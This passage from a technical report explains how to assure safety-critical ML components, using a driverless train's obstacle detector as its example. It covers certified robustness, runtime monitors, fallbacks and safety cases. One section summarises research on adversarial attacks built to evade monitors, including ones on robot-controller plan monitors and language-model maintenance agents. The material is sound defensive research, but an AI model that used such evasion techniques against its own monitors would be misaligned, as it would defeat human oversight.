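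The constraint reduces accuracy, and for years such networks did badly on large photographs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) improved their performance by scaling up to two billion parameters. Its largest network labels 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly and certifies 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. This is a clear advance on earlier networks of this type, but a small guarantee would not justify using a detector that is wrong on many more ordinary images. As with adversarial training, the developer would have to measure the loss of accuracy on the train's own footage.

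Transformers, the design behind language models and many recent vision systems, are especially hard to certify. Their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

### Smoothing with random noise

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network because it uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of the input image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the network on all of them. The most common label becomes the answer.

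A slight change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the votes can shift only so far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the answer can't change within the ℓ₂ radius

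R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ is the probability of the most common label and p₂ that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the train detector answers "obstacle" for 99% of noisy copies and "clear" for 1%:

R = 0.125 × [2.33 − (−2.33)] ≈ 0.58

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the method to inputs that mix different kinds of data.

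The software can't calculate the probabilities exactly, so it estimates them from a sample of copies and uses a cautious limit. If all 1,000 copies in a sample get the same label, p₁ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. If all 100,000 copies in a larger sample get the same label, the radius rises only to 0.95. At ten images a second, even 1,000 copies per image would require 10,000 network runs a second.

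The remaining 0.1% also matters on a railway, because at 36,000 images an hour, up to 36 certificates an hour could overstate the radius. An overstated radius doesn't make the label wrong, but the certificate then doesn't prove that the label holds throughout that radius.

Adding more noise increases the radius but lowers accuracy, because it makes the images harder to recognise. The table compares the original smoothing results on ImageNet with those of Hu and colleagues.

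| Method | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing (2019) | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing (2019) | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Limited sensitivity (2026) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Limited sensitivity (2026) | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1.0, the 2019 smoothing method still does better than the newest network with limited sensitivity, but the network needs only one run and has no sampling error. Smoothing is probably the better choice for a developer examining recorded footage overnight, while only the network is fast enough to use on the moving train.

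### How small the certified changes are

A radius of 0.58 sounds large for pixel values between 0 and 1, but it has to cover the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads the change evenly, each value may move by

0.58 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0015

That is less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker may concentrate the change instead, but a sticker soon exceeds the limit. If it changes 1% of the values by 0.5 each, its size is

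√(1,505 × 0.5²) ≈ 19

This is more than 30 times the certified radius, so the certificate proves nothing about the sticker, which may or may not work. Cohen and colleagues found that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, so they may allow somewhat larger radii, but hardly 30 times larger.

In principle, solvers can handle a sticker directly if the developer lets the pixels under it take any value and fixes all the others. But such wide ranges make the bounds loose, and every position, size and background would need its own proof.

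Proofs about realistic changes to a scene have similar limits. One set of problems in the competition concerns a robot's camera that shifts slightly while it looks at an object. The examples of permitted movement are 0.01 mm and 0.00025 degrees, far less than a camera shakes on a moving train.

Another set of problems adds a second network, which generates a picture of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. The solver checks whether the distance estimated by the network under test stays close to the true one. With only five inputs, the best tools settled 20 of 21 problems, proving eight and refuting 12. These proofs are closer to what the railway wants to know because they cover changes in the scene instead of faint noise. But they apply only to pictures the second network can generate, and nobody has proved that these include everything the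 camera will see.

### Certificates that depend on luck in training

Training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order, both controlled by a number called the seed. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and tried to certify each on the same 100 images. Their accuracies were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. When each input value could change by up to 0.007, an average of 54.3% of the images were certified, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On images of frost on Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

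Le and Cao compare this with 11 papers that report better certified robustness without giving a confidence interval. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, so they argue that many such gains could be due to luck. That claim goes further than their experiment supports. They trained their networks in the ordinary way, while the papers mostly concern methods designed to produce certificates, whose results may vary less. The 28.9-point difference was also measured at the size of input change where the networks differed most. And an image counted as uncertified if the solver reached its five-minute limit, so some of the variation may reflect how hard the networks are to analyse.

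A certificate applies to only one set of weights. If the developer retrains the train detector, all its certificates lapse, even when accuracy stays the same to a tenth of a percentage point.

Le and Cao also object to training many networks and keeping the one with the most certificates. They compared how well networks did on two halves of the images, and the correlation was at least 0.97 for the digits but as low as 0.31 for the Mars images. Each half had only 50 images, so chance alone would weaken the correlation. A developer can still choose the best of several networks, since the railway will install that one, but should report its certified accuracy on images not used to choose it.

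### A wrong answer can have a certificate too

Cullen and colleagues object to treating certificates as a security guarantee. A certificate proves that the label stays the same under small changes to the image, but not that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. If a printed pattern already hides an object from the train detector, the network outputs "clear", and the software may well certify that no slight change would alter this output.

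One example in the literature is a classifier that gives the same answer with probability 0.75 for every input. At a noise level σ of 0.25, the smoothing formula gives it a certified radius of 0.17 on every image. A person detector that always favored "clear" in this way would have its wrong answer certified whenever a person was present.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the certified radius for an image knows that no smaller change will work and can start by trying larger ones. They therefore want only trusted people to see certificates. Showing certified radii on the driver's screen could also give false confidence, because drivers may take "certified" to mean "correct".

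The objection is right about a single image whose true label nobody knows, unless the attacker can't change an image by more than r and the image that reaches the network has a certificate of at least r. The original image then lies within the certified radius, so the attack can't have changed its label. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for attackers with such a limit, but no such limit applies to a person with a sticker beside a railway line.

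### What a certificate is still good for

People have already labelled the test footage, so the developer can count certificates for correct answers only. Suppose 1,000 images contain a person. The detector finds the person in 950 of them, and 700 of these answers have a certificate at the chosen radius. The best attack within that radius makes the detector miss the person in 150 of the 950. The number of images on which the detector stays correct under every change within that radius is therefore between 700 and 800. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend combining certificates and attacks in this way for individual inputs. A wide gap between the two figures means that either the proofs are too cautious or the attacks are too weak.

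If most of the images without certificates show people at dusk, the developer knows to collect more footage of people in that light. Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable information the method gives in service. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest using a low radius to trigger a fallback, a slower check or human intervention. For the train, the fallback could be to slow down until the radar confirms that the line is clear.

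Proofs are most valuable where engineers can specify the right answer for a range of inputs. If the bearing model must warn whenever vibration and temperature both exceed stated limits, a solver can check every combination of readings in that range. The objection of Cullen and colleagues doesn't apply to such a proof, because the requirement defines the correct answer. The proof also holds against any attacker who heats the sensor or shakes the bearing, as long as the readings that reach the model stay within the range.

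## Monitoring the component in operation

Proofs and test results apply only within the range of conditions they cover. A runtime monitor is a separate check on a component in service that triggers a fallback when conditions leave that range or an output looks wrong. EASA requires monitors but leaves most of the methods and thresholds to the applicant.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors of operating conditions, of similarity to the training data, and of the model's own behaviour. Checks on confidence and physical plausibility both belong to the last group but need different methods.

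### Operating conditions and unfamiliar images

A monitor of the operational design domain is usually a set of rules about sensor readings. Dario and colleagues built one for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It accepts an image only if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, rolls by no more than 10 degrees and meets four similar limits. Engineers can verify such rules with conventional methods, but the rules cover only what the system measures. The design domain also required clear weather, but the monitor did not check for it because the dataset contained no weather readings.

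A second monitor can compare each image with the training data. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in every training image, and rejected new images that were extreme on any of the four. If each check rejects the most extreme 1% of ordinary images, the four together reject up to 4%. On the train, that would be up to 1,440 images an hour.

The Mahalanobis distance is a more general measure of unfamiliarity. It describes an image by a list of numbers z, often taken from one of the network's last layers:

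D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here μ is the average list for the training images, and Σ records how the numbers vary together. A deviation counts more in directions where the training images hardly vary. If z comes from the network itself, a large distance can mean either that the image is unusual or that the network has misread it.

A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images may reject some that the component can handle safely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. The robot should work equally well under black ceilings, but a monitor may reject every image there.

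### Confidence and calibration

The simplest confidence monitor rejects an output when the network's highest probability is below a threshold. The probabilities mean what they appear to mean only if the network is calibrated, so that 90% of the outputs with 90% confidence are correct. To measure this, testers sort *N* outputs into groups of similar confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

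where n_b is the number of outputs in group *b*. If the detector labels 1,000 images "clear" with 95% confidence and 900 of them are clear, that group is off by five percentage points.

Temperature scaling is a common correction. It divides the network's scores by a number T, which the developer chooses using separate labelled images. For two labels whose scores differ by s, the confidence becomes

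1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

With s = 4, the confidence is 98.2% at T = 1 and 88.1% at T = 2. Because the train detector has only two labels, the correction doesn't change which images have the lowest confidence. It makes the threshold easier to interpret but doesn't improve how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

A perfectly calibrated detector can still be useless. If 1% of images contain an obstacle, a network that always outputs "clear" with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated and misses every obstacle. The developer should therefore also report how many people the network misses with confidence above the threshold. Calibration can also fail when conditions change. For example, a network that is right 95% of the time in summer may be right less often in snow at the same stated confidence.

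### Outputs that physics rules out

A plausibility monitor checks whether successive outputs could describe real objects. An object's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so as the train approaches a stationary object, the height should grow by a factor of

d / (d − v × t)

At 100 km/h, the train covers 27.8 metres in a second. An object 100 metres away should look 38% taller a second later, while a stain on the lens stays the same size. At 400 metres the growth is only 7%, which may be too small to measure. This check requires the network to output a box around each object. It can also flag a person whose box disappears between two images, but not a person the network never detected.

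### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects 0.1% of images produces 36 false alarms an hour.

One remedy is to require three alarms in a row. False alarms are correlated, just as misses are, because the shadow that triggers one is probably still there a tenth of a second later. The remedy therefore helps less than it would if the images were independent, in which case the chance of a false alarm would fall to 0.001³, or one in a billion, and a train running continuously would have one about once every three years.

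Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing in the next image. The 36 rejected images an hour then form about 3.6 episodes, averaging ten images each. Of these episodes, 81% (0.9²) last at least three images, so the rule still leaves 2.9 false alarms an hour. Requiring 30 rejected images in a row reduces this to about one every six hours, but by then the train has travelled more than 80 metres. The developer should measure how long false alarms last on recorded journeys before choosing the rule.

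### What monitors catch in realistic conditions

Dario and colleagues evaluate monitors with three shares of all images:

- **Safety gain:** wrong outputs that the monitor rejects.
- **Residual hazard:** wrong outputs that it accepts.
- **Availability cost:** correct outputs that it rejects.

The runway network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images of runways it had not seen in training. The model-behaviour monitor recorded the range of the network's internal values for correct detections and rejected outputs when those values fell outside that range. The last column of the table shows the safety gain from rejecting at random as many images as the monitor rejected.

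| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Similarity to training data | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors rejected about half of the wrong outputs, but also 39% of the correct ones. Of the outputs they accepted, 17.7% were still wrong. The first two monitors did barely better than chance at finding errors. Judging the design-domain monitor this way is a little unfair, because it is supposed to reject images taken outside the approved conditions even if the network gets them right. Dario and colleagues also counted an output as wrong unless its box closely matched the runway. They conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

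The next test used degraded images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The training-data monitor rejected every image, which is the right response to a broken camera, but the model-behaviour monitor caught only 6% of the errors. Under medium frosted blur, the training-data monitor caught only 16% of the errors. In medium fog, it rejected most of the images that the network handled correctly. A single detection rate for "bad weather" would hide these differences.

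Monitors can also look for a change across many images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares recent scores with reference scores:

D = the largest value of |F₀(s) − Fₜ(s)| for any score s

F₀(s) is the share of reference scores at or below s, and Fₜ(s) is the same share for the recent window. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used this test on systems that screen text for harmful content. The test detected 86.8% of the shifts across the whole experiment, and with windows of 100 texts the average delay was about 40 texts. Most of the shifts replaced harmless text with harmful prompts, so a slow change such as dirt building up on a lens may be harder to detect. On mixed real traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless the researchers recalibrated the monitor.

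On the train, a delay of 40 images would last four seconds, or 111 metres of travel. Checking images one at a time is quicker, but *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that it may be only modestly accurate. The railway could use single-image checks to slow a train and longer windows to schedule maintenance. For scheduling maintenance, the monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) is more useful than one that detects any change, because it raises an alarm only when the model's expected loss has risen too far above its normal level. It also limits the probability of a false alarm.

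### Attackers who also target the monitor

An attacker who knows about the monitor can include it in the search for a harmful change:

minimise −loss(x + δ) + β × suspicion(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first term makes the network's answer more wrong, the second lowers the monitor's score, and β sets the balance between them. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests its own detector of adversarial examples this way. Each of the detector's two suspicion scores was generally most vulnerable to attacks that targeted it directly, which is a reason to combine them.

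A monitor that catches simple attacks can miss most attacks designed to evade it. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studied robot controllers that write a plan before they act, with a monitor that checks whether the plan and the action agree. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught every attack that simply swapped one object for another in the plan. It caught only 6.7% and 1.3% of two attacks designed to evade it, so it flagged them less often than ordinary behaviour. It caught 19% to 38% of attacks that made gradient-based changes to the camera images.

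A monitor that relies on past behaviour can also fail when an attacker has influenced the record of that behaviour. *ConfGuard* (2026) protects language-model agents that use predictions of a machine's remaining life to plan maintenance. A plain range check caught none of the attacks, because the false predictions stayed within the permitted range. A check that also used the machine's history caught every attack before it caused harm, except those in which the attacker had been covertly shaping that history since the wear began, all of which it missed. This covert attacker was idealised and probably more powerful than a real one. Even so, a railway can take the simple precaution of comparing the bearing model's predictions with occasional manual inspections, which someone who heats a sensor can't alter.

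The same covert attacker could force a false alarm in 63.8% of the periods when the machine was healthy. If every alarm stops a train, the attacker could use these false alarms to stop trains.

### Handing over to a simpler system

The usual fallback design has two channels. The learned component has control while the monitor detects no problem. Otherwise, a switch gives control to a simple channel that engineers have verified by conventional methods. For the train, the simple channel could limit the speed so that the radar alone is sufficient. A low robustness certificate could trigger the same switch.

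Suppose the radar reliably detects obstacles at 150 metres, the system takes one second to react and the train brakes at 1 m/s². The highest safe speed v then satisfies

v × 1 + v² / (2 × 1) = 150, so v ≈ 16.3 m/s, or 59 km/h

Slowing to this speed from 100 km/h takes about 11 seconds and 250 metres. If the monitor raises its alarm only when the train enters a fog bank, the train travels those 250 metres too fast for its radar. The alarm has to come earlier, perhaps from a visibility sensor farther up the line.

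*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of robot control, calls for testing a monitor's usable lead time as well as its false alarms and misses, with thresholds set on separate data. It also points out that aborting an action doesn't recover the task. The developer therefore has to test the monitor, the switch and the fallback together. A late alarm is no better than a missed one, yet Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report a monitor's running time and even fewer report its worst case.

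The two channels also must not fail for the same reason. A radar that shares a power supply or a software library with the camera may fail along with it. Many monitors are themselves learned models, and these need their own evidence.

### When no safe state is available

A stationary train is usually safe, but not if it is on fire in a tunnel or passengers climb out onto the neighbouring track. An aircraft in flight can't stop. A spacecraft that switches off its thrusters close to another satellite keeps drifting and may hit it.

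In these cases the fallback has to continue the task, even if it performs less well. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) suggests that interpretable components could take over when a black box behaves unexpectedly. Hodge and colleagues describe a more ambitious approach, FORTRESS, in which large general-purpose models generate a fallback plan during operation. FORTRESS accepts a plan as safe if it isn't close to a known failure state. This check gives no protection against unanticipated failures, and nobody can verify the plan in advance.

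The safer solution is to avoid situations the fallback can't handle. A spacecraft can approach its target along a path that would miss it if the thrusters failed. A train whose monitor has raised a warning can stop before a tunnel instead of inside it.

### What SAFEXPLAIN and safe.trAIn achieved

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, built reusable designs of this kind. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the designs depend on whether the learned software supplies additional safety information, intervenes in managing safety or performs the safety function itself. The project's monitors look for three problems:

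- The input differs from the training data, as when a dog appears in front of a system trained to identify only people.
- The model is unreliable for this input even though the input resembles the training data.
- The input contains too little information, for example because two objects overlap.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. More training footage may solve the first problem, but the third may need a second camera.

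insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a common demonstrator with replaceable blocks for inference, supervision and diagnostics, which the partners adapted to each sector.

| Sector | Task of the learned component |
|---|---|
| Space | Identifying a satellite and estimating its position and orientation during docking |
| Cars | Supporting assisted braking |
| Rail | Finding anomalies in signalling or onboard diagnostics |

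The rail demonstrator is less ambitious than the project's original case study. AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a system that would find people and obstacles on the track and at the train doors, then help a driverless train avoid them.

The space case has the clearest result. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* reports a live simulation of a spacecraft approaching a satellite, in which the partners added sensor noise, delayed images and altered the model. The diagnostics detected every anomaly, and a separate safety module kept assessing whether docking was still feasible. The simulation shows that the parts work together on one computer. But the partners chose the anomalies, and detecting all of them does not establish the false-alarm rate or how well the diagnostics would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

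The German project safe.trAIn worked on obstacle detection for a driverless regional train, which is almost exactly the train detector's problem. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) describe the project's safety argument in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. They found suitable evidence for many concerns, including explainability and robustness, but could not show that the project had dealt with rare situations, uncertainty or data drift, all of which require reliable monitoring in service. Fraunhofer IKS developed PROWL for rare situations. It detects objects outside the design domain without needing labelled examples. Methods also exist for drift, but the project had not applied them to the train.

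### Checking coverage of the design domain

A monitor that accepts everything inside the design domain is only as good as the tests of that domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divide each operating condition into ranges and list all the combinations. They remove those that are impossible or demonstrably uncritical, then calculate

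coverage = remaining combinations with at least one test / all remaining combinations

The required result is 1. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the method removed about 60% of the combinations. For example, when two aircraft are seconds from their closest approach, a large difference in altitude can no longer turn into a conflict.

Suppose the train developer uses five levels of rain, four of light, six of speed and ten of distance, which gives 1,200 combinations. If 200 of these are impossible and the tests cover 950 of the rest, coverage is 95%. The list of 50 gaps is more useful than the percentage, because the developer can collect footage for them and, until then, have the monitor treat them as outside the design domain. Even full coverage, with one test per combination, wouldn't show that the detector works throughout each combination. It also wouldn't account for conditions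 the developer left out, such as graffiti on a platform wall.

### What to record

EASA distinguishes three uses of recordings: the operator checks that people are using the system safely, the developer looks for drift from the original assumptions, and investigators reconstruct accidents. Investigators may also need voice communications or images of the user's workstation, to find out when cooperation between the person and the system broke down. EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder to one built into the AI system.

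Besides the images and labels, the train's recorder should store the confidences, the radar data, each monitor's score and threshold, the version of the weights, and the time of every switch to the fallback. At half a megabyte per image, the images take up 18 gigabytes an hour. The railway can overwrite most of them after a few days, but it should keep a random sample of ordinary images as well as those around alarms, since a missed person may not trigger an alarm. Having people check the sample would let the railway estimate how often the detector and monitor fail together.

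### Responding to a suspected attack

In the first seconds after an alarm, nobody can tell an attack from a dirty lens, and the train's response shouldn't depend on which it is. CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* lists a 2025 paper on distinguishing the two in object detection, but such a test is better suited to investigating the alarm later than to controlling the brakes. The train should respond to any alarm by slowing to the speed its radar supports, and stop only if the radar detects something or also fails. An attacker who forces an alarm would then cause a delay instead of an emergency stop.

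Staff can narrow down the cause by comparing trains. If several trains raise alarms at the same place, the cause is probably something beside the line, and the railway can impose a local speed limit while it protects the track for an inspection. Alarms on one train in many places suggest a faulty camera. If the whole fleet is affected after an update, staff should suspect the update first, and the railway should return to the previous signed version if that version has no known dangerous fault.

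Before anyone restarts or repairs the unit, they should copy the recordings and compute the hash of the installed weights, because a restart may destroy the evidence. They also shouldn't add the suspicious images straight to the training data, since an attacker may have staged them for that purpose.

Retraining the detector overnight and installing it everywhere would be a mistake, because the new network would have no valid certificates or test results and might miss people the old one found. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider detecting drift feasible but responding to it harder, because retraining can also require slow and costly changes to the design domain. Hodge and colleagues add that the monitor and the safety case may need updating too. Until that work is complete, the railway can keep the affected trains at the lower speed.

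## Building the safety argument and judging it

By the end of development, the developer of the train detector has test results, certificates, attack reports, heat maps and monitoring plans. The developer has to connect these in a safety case, because none of them alone shows that the train is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

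### From a claim down to the evidence

Developers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of diagram symbols. The main claim goes at the top. A strategy explains how to split it into sub-claims, and the developer keeps splitting until each sub-claim is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. Other symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications. An assessor can start by looking for diamonds, which mark claims that still need support.

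*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme made up of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Suppose the claim is that the train detector recognises people in rain, and the evidence is that it found 970 of 1,000 people in rainy test footage. In the argument, engineers have to explain why that footage resembles rain on this line and why 97% per image is enough. This step is easy to leave out because the claim and the figure look convincing together.

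### AMLAS, a method for learned components

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a method from the University of York. Its six stages run alongside development. Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a ready-made part of the argument tree with blanks for the developer to fill in. The worked example is a car's camera system that detects stop signs.

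| Stage | Stop-sign example | Equivalent for the train detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames | Confirm an obstacle before the train is 386 metres away |
| 2. Requirements for the model | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 in stated rain, fog and glare | Limits on late and false alarms in stated weather |
| 3. Data | Remove German signs that don't occur on British roads | Use footage with this railway's track, signals and work clothing |
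| 4. Training | Log every design choice and the reason for it | Record why the developer chose the pre-trained network |
| 5. Verification | Test on unseen images, including fog combined with low light | Test on unseen footage with many people at dusk and in rain |
| 6. Deployment | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer | Repeat the tests on the onboard computer, with the monitors running |

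The second stage is the hardest to get right. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and inaccurate locations in one score. A network could therefore reach 0.90 while missing more signs than the first stage allows, if it made few enough errors of the other kinds. Paterson and colleagues require the developer to justify the threshold, but separate limits for each kind of error would be easier to defend.

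The example also requires a lot of data, with images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels listed for these six features give 1,728 combinations. The developers have too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. An assessor should then ask for evidence that the network responds to synthetic rain as it does to real rain.

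AMLAS keeps the verification data away from the people who train the model. If they could see the failures and retrain after each one, they would gradually fit the model to that data.

Safety arguments can also turn out to be incomplete after deployment. When a team applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue, and the result would still count as a success when measuring accuracy. The team had to return to the hazard analysis, which provides input to the first stage of AMLAS.

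Other teams have used AMLAS for sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. These uses show that developers can follow the method, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method, and they list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the developer needs a separate argument for the rest of the train.

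### When to take a patient off a ventilator

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) built part of a safety case for a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean having to put it back urgently, while removing it too late prolongs discomfort and the risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement was that the prediction should be timely.

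| Sub-claim | Evidence | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this study | Open |
| The choice of model weighs performance against explainability | Comparison of six types of model | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Partly supported |
| The software is correctly built | None in this study | Open |
| The model performs well | The same comparison of models | Supported |
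| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Needs more evidence |
| Predictions rest on clinically valid factors | DeepLIFT scores, medical literature and clinicians' review | Supported |

The network had an AUC of 0.923, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, the best of the readable models, reached 0.827. This gap is a good reason to choose the network over the readable models, but weaker evidence that it performs well enough to be safe. The argument also includes no limit on how many patients the network may release too early.

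The team used influence functions to help decide which patients to train on. Some patients in the records had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours, possibly because doctors had removed it too soon. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, and found only a slight difference in accuracy. They then picked a patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the early-removal cases correctly predicted that this patient still needed the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

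To find out which training patients had contributed to the mistake, the team calculated

influence = −∇L(test patient)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training patient)

L is the loss, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and H describes how the average training loss curves around those weights. The result estimates how the loss for the test patient would change if the training patient counted slightly more. A positive value means the training patient made the prediction worse.

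Three of the 15 most harmful training patients were failed cases, and the team left all failed cases out of the final training data. The decision was plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one test patient, and three in 15 is about what chance would produce if a fifth of the training patients were failed cases. Comparing the two networks' errors on many patients would have supported the sub-claim more directly.

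**DeepLIFT** is an attribution method that compares each unit's activity for a patient with its activity for a reference input. The features with the highest average importance across the dataset were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Clinicians agreed with this ranking, which was consistent with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

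Such a review can reveal that a model relies on something absurd. But the average can hide bad reasoning about individual patients. The reference input also combined the lowest recorded value of every feature, so it probably describes no real patient. And agreement with clinicians doesn't show that the scores match what the network computes.

Counterfactuals, which are altered patient records that reverse the network's prediction, were meant to show robustness. The network's prediction for one 78-year-old woman was that she should stay on the ventilator. A method called DiCE found three counterfactuals for her, each changing at least five of the 25 features. Jia and colleagues consider the prediction robust for that patient but say that many more patients are needed.

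The result is weak even for her. DiCE looks for varied examples as well as close ones, so it may have missed a smaller change. All three records also changed the result of a spontaneous breathing test from "no result" to "successfully completed". A patient who has just passed that test may well be ready, so the change in prediction looks sensible and is little help in judging whether the model resists small errors in the readings.

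Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable because they let clinicians apply their judgement to a model they can't read. They also consider explanations insufficient, because researchers have no agreed way to evaluate them, post hoc explanations can't match the model completely, and describing a model's behaviour doesn't justify it. No hospital had used the network when they wrote, and they expected that such systems would often need clinical trials before deployment.

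### Could explanations become a route to certification?

Vinuesa and colleagues go further. In January 2026 they proposed moving from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", with explanations playing a role similar to structural inspection. Performance tests would remain, but certification would also rest on three kinds of explanation evidence:

- **Agreement with physics:** engineers check explanations against conservation laws and other established knowledge.
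- **Stress tests:** engineers examine how explanations change under extreme or unfamiliar conditions.
- **Uncertainty:** inconsistent attributions serve as a warning that the model lacks knowledge.

The first idea suits the railway's bearing model, because engineers know how load and friction affect temperature. It is much less useful for the camera, because no physical law specifies which pixels show a person. The third idea needs calibration before anyone can rely on it, because attributions can also vary between equally good models. Vinuesa and colleagues illustrate their ideas mainly with fluid mechanics and report no trial in which a regulator used explanations to certify a component.

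Safety standards for England's health service already require a hazard log and a clinical safety case. In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) proposes adding explanations to these documents at five points: hazard identification, validation, clinical evaluation, release justification, and monitoring in service.

In a simulated sepsis warning system, SHAP values show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The developers record a new hazard, because the model might miss unusual cases, and then retrain the model. This is a sensible use of an explanation, since it gives them something to investigate. The evidence that retraining worked is less convincing, because it consists of better-balanced SHAP values and plausible LIME explanations. The developers would also need to count how many unusual cases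 the new model misses.

Gigiu calls explanations corroborative rather than conclusive, but also describes them as core safety evidence. The first description is easier to defend. Gigiu published the framework before anyone had tested it in a working NHS service, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses such as clinical documentation.

Some engineers doubt that certification needs explanations. Ford, quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, would verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it uses a neural network or conventional software. This works well where testers can cover the behaviour that matters. They can't test the train detector on every scene, so explanations may still help them decide what to test next.

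### A small argument for the train detector

Suppose the main claim is that a driverless train travelling at up to 100 km/h will brake in time for obstacles on this line in the stated weather. The developer needs sub-claims about ordinary performance, the network's reliance on the right features, attacks, and camera failures. If a remote supervisor reviews the outputs, the argument also needs a sub-claim about the supervisor.

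The table grades evidence as "direct" if it measures what is claimed, "weak" if it makes the claim somewhat more likely, and "fault-finding" if it only helps engineers decide what to investigate.

| Evidence | Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches to obstacles, replayed through the complete system | The train brakes in time | Direct | Counts the outcome that matters |
| False camera output during track tests | The train stays safe when the camera is wrong | Direct | The cause of the false output doesn't matter |
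| Marker posts pasted into images, with a count of changed labels | The network doesn't rely on marker posts | Direct | Tests the suspected shortcut itself |
| Supervisor trial with planted errors | Supervisors catch wrong outputs | Direct, but probably optimistic | Errors are more common than in service |
| Attacks that failed | No printed pattern hides an obstacle | Weak | A different search may succeed |
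| Robustness certificates | No printed pattern hides an obstacle | Weak | They cover only faint changes |
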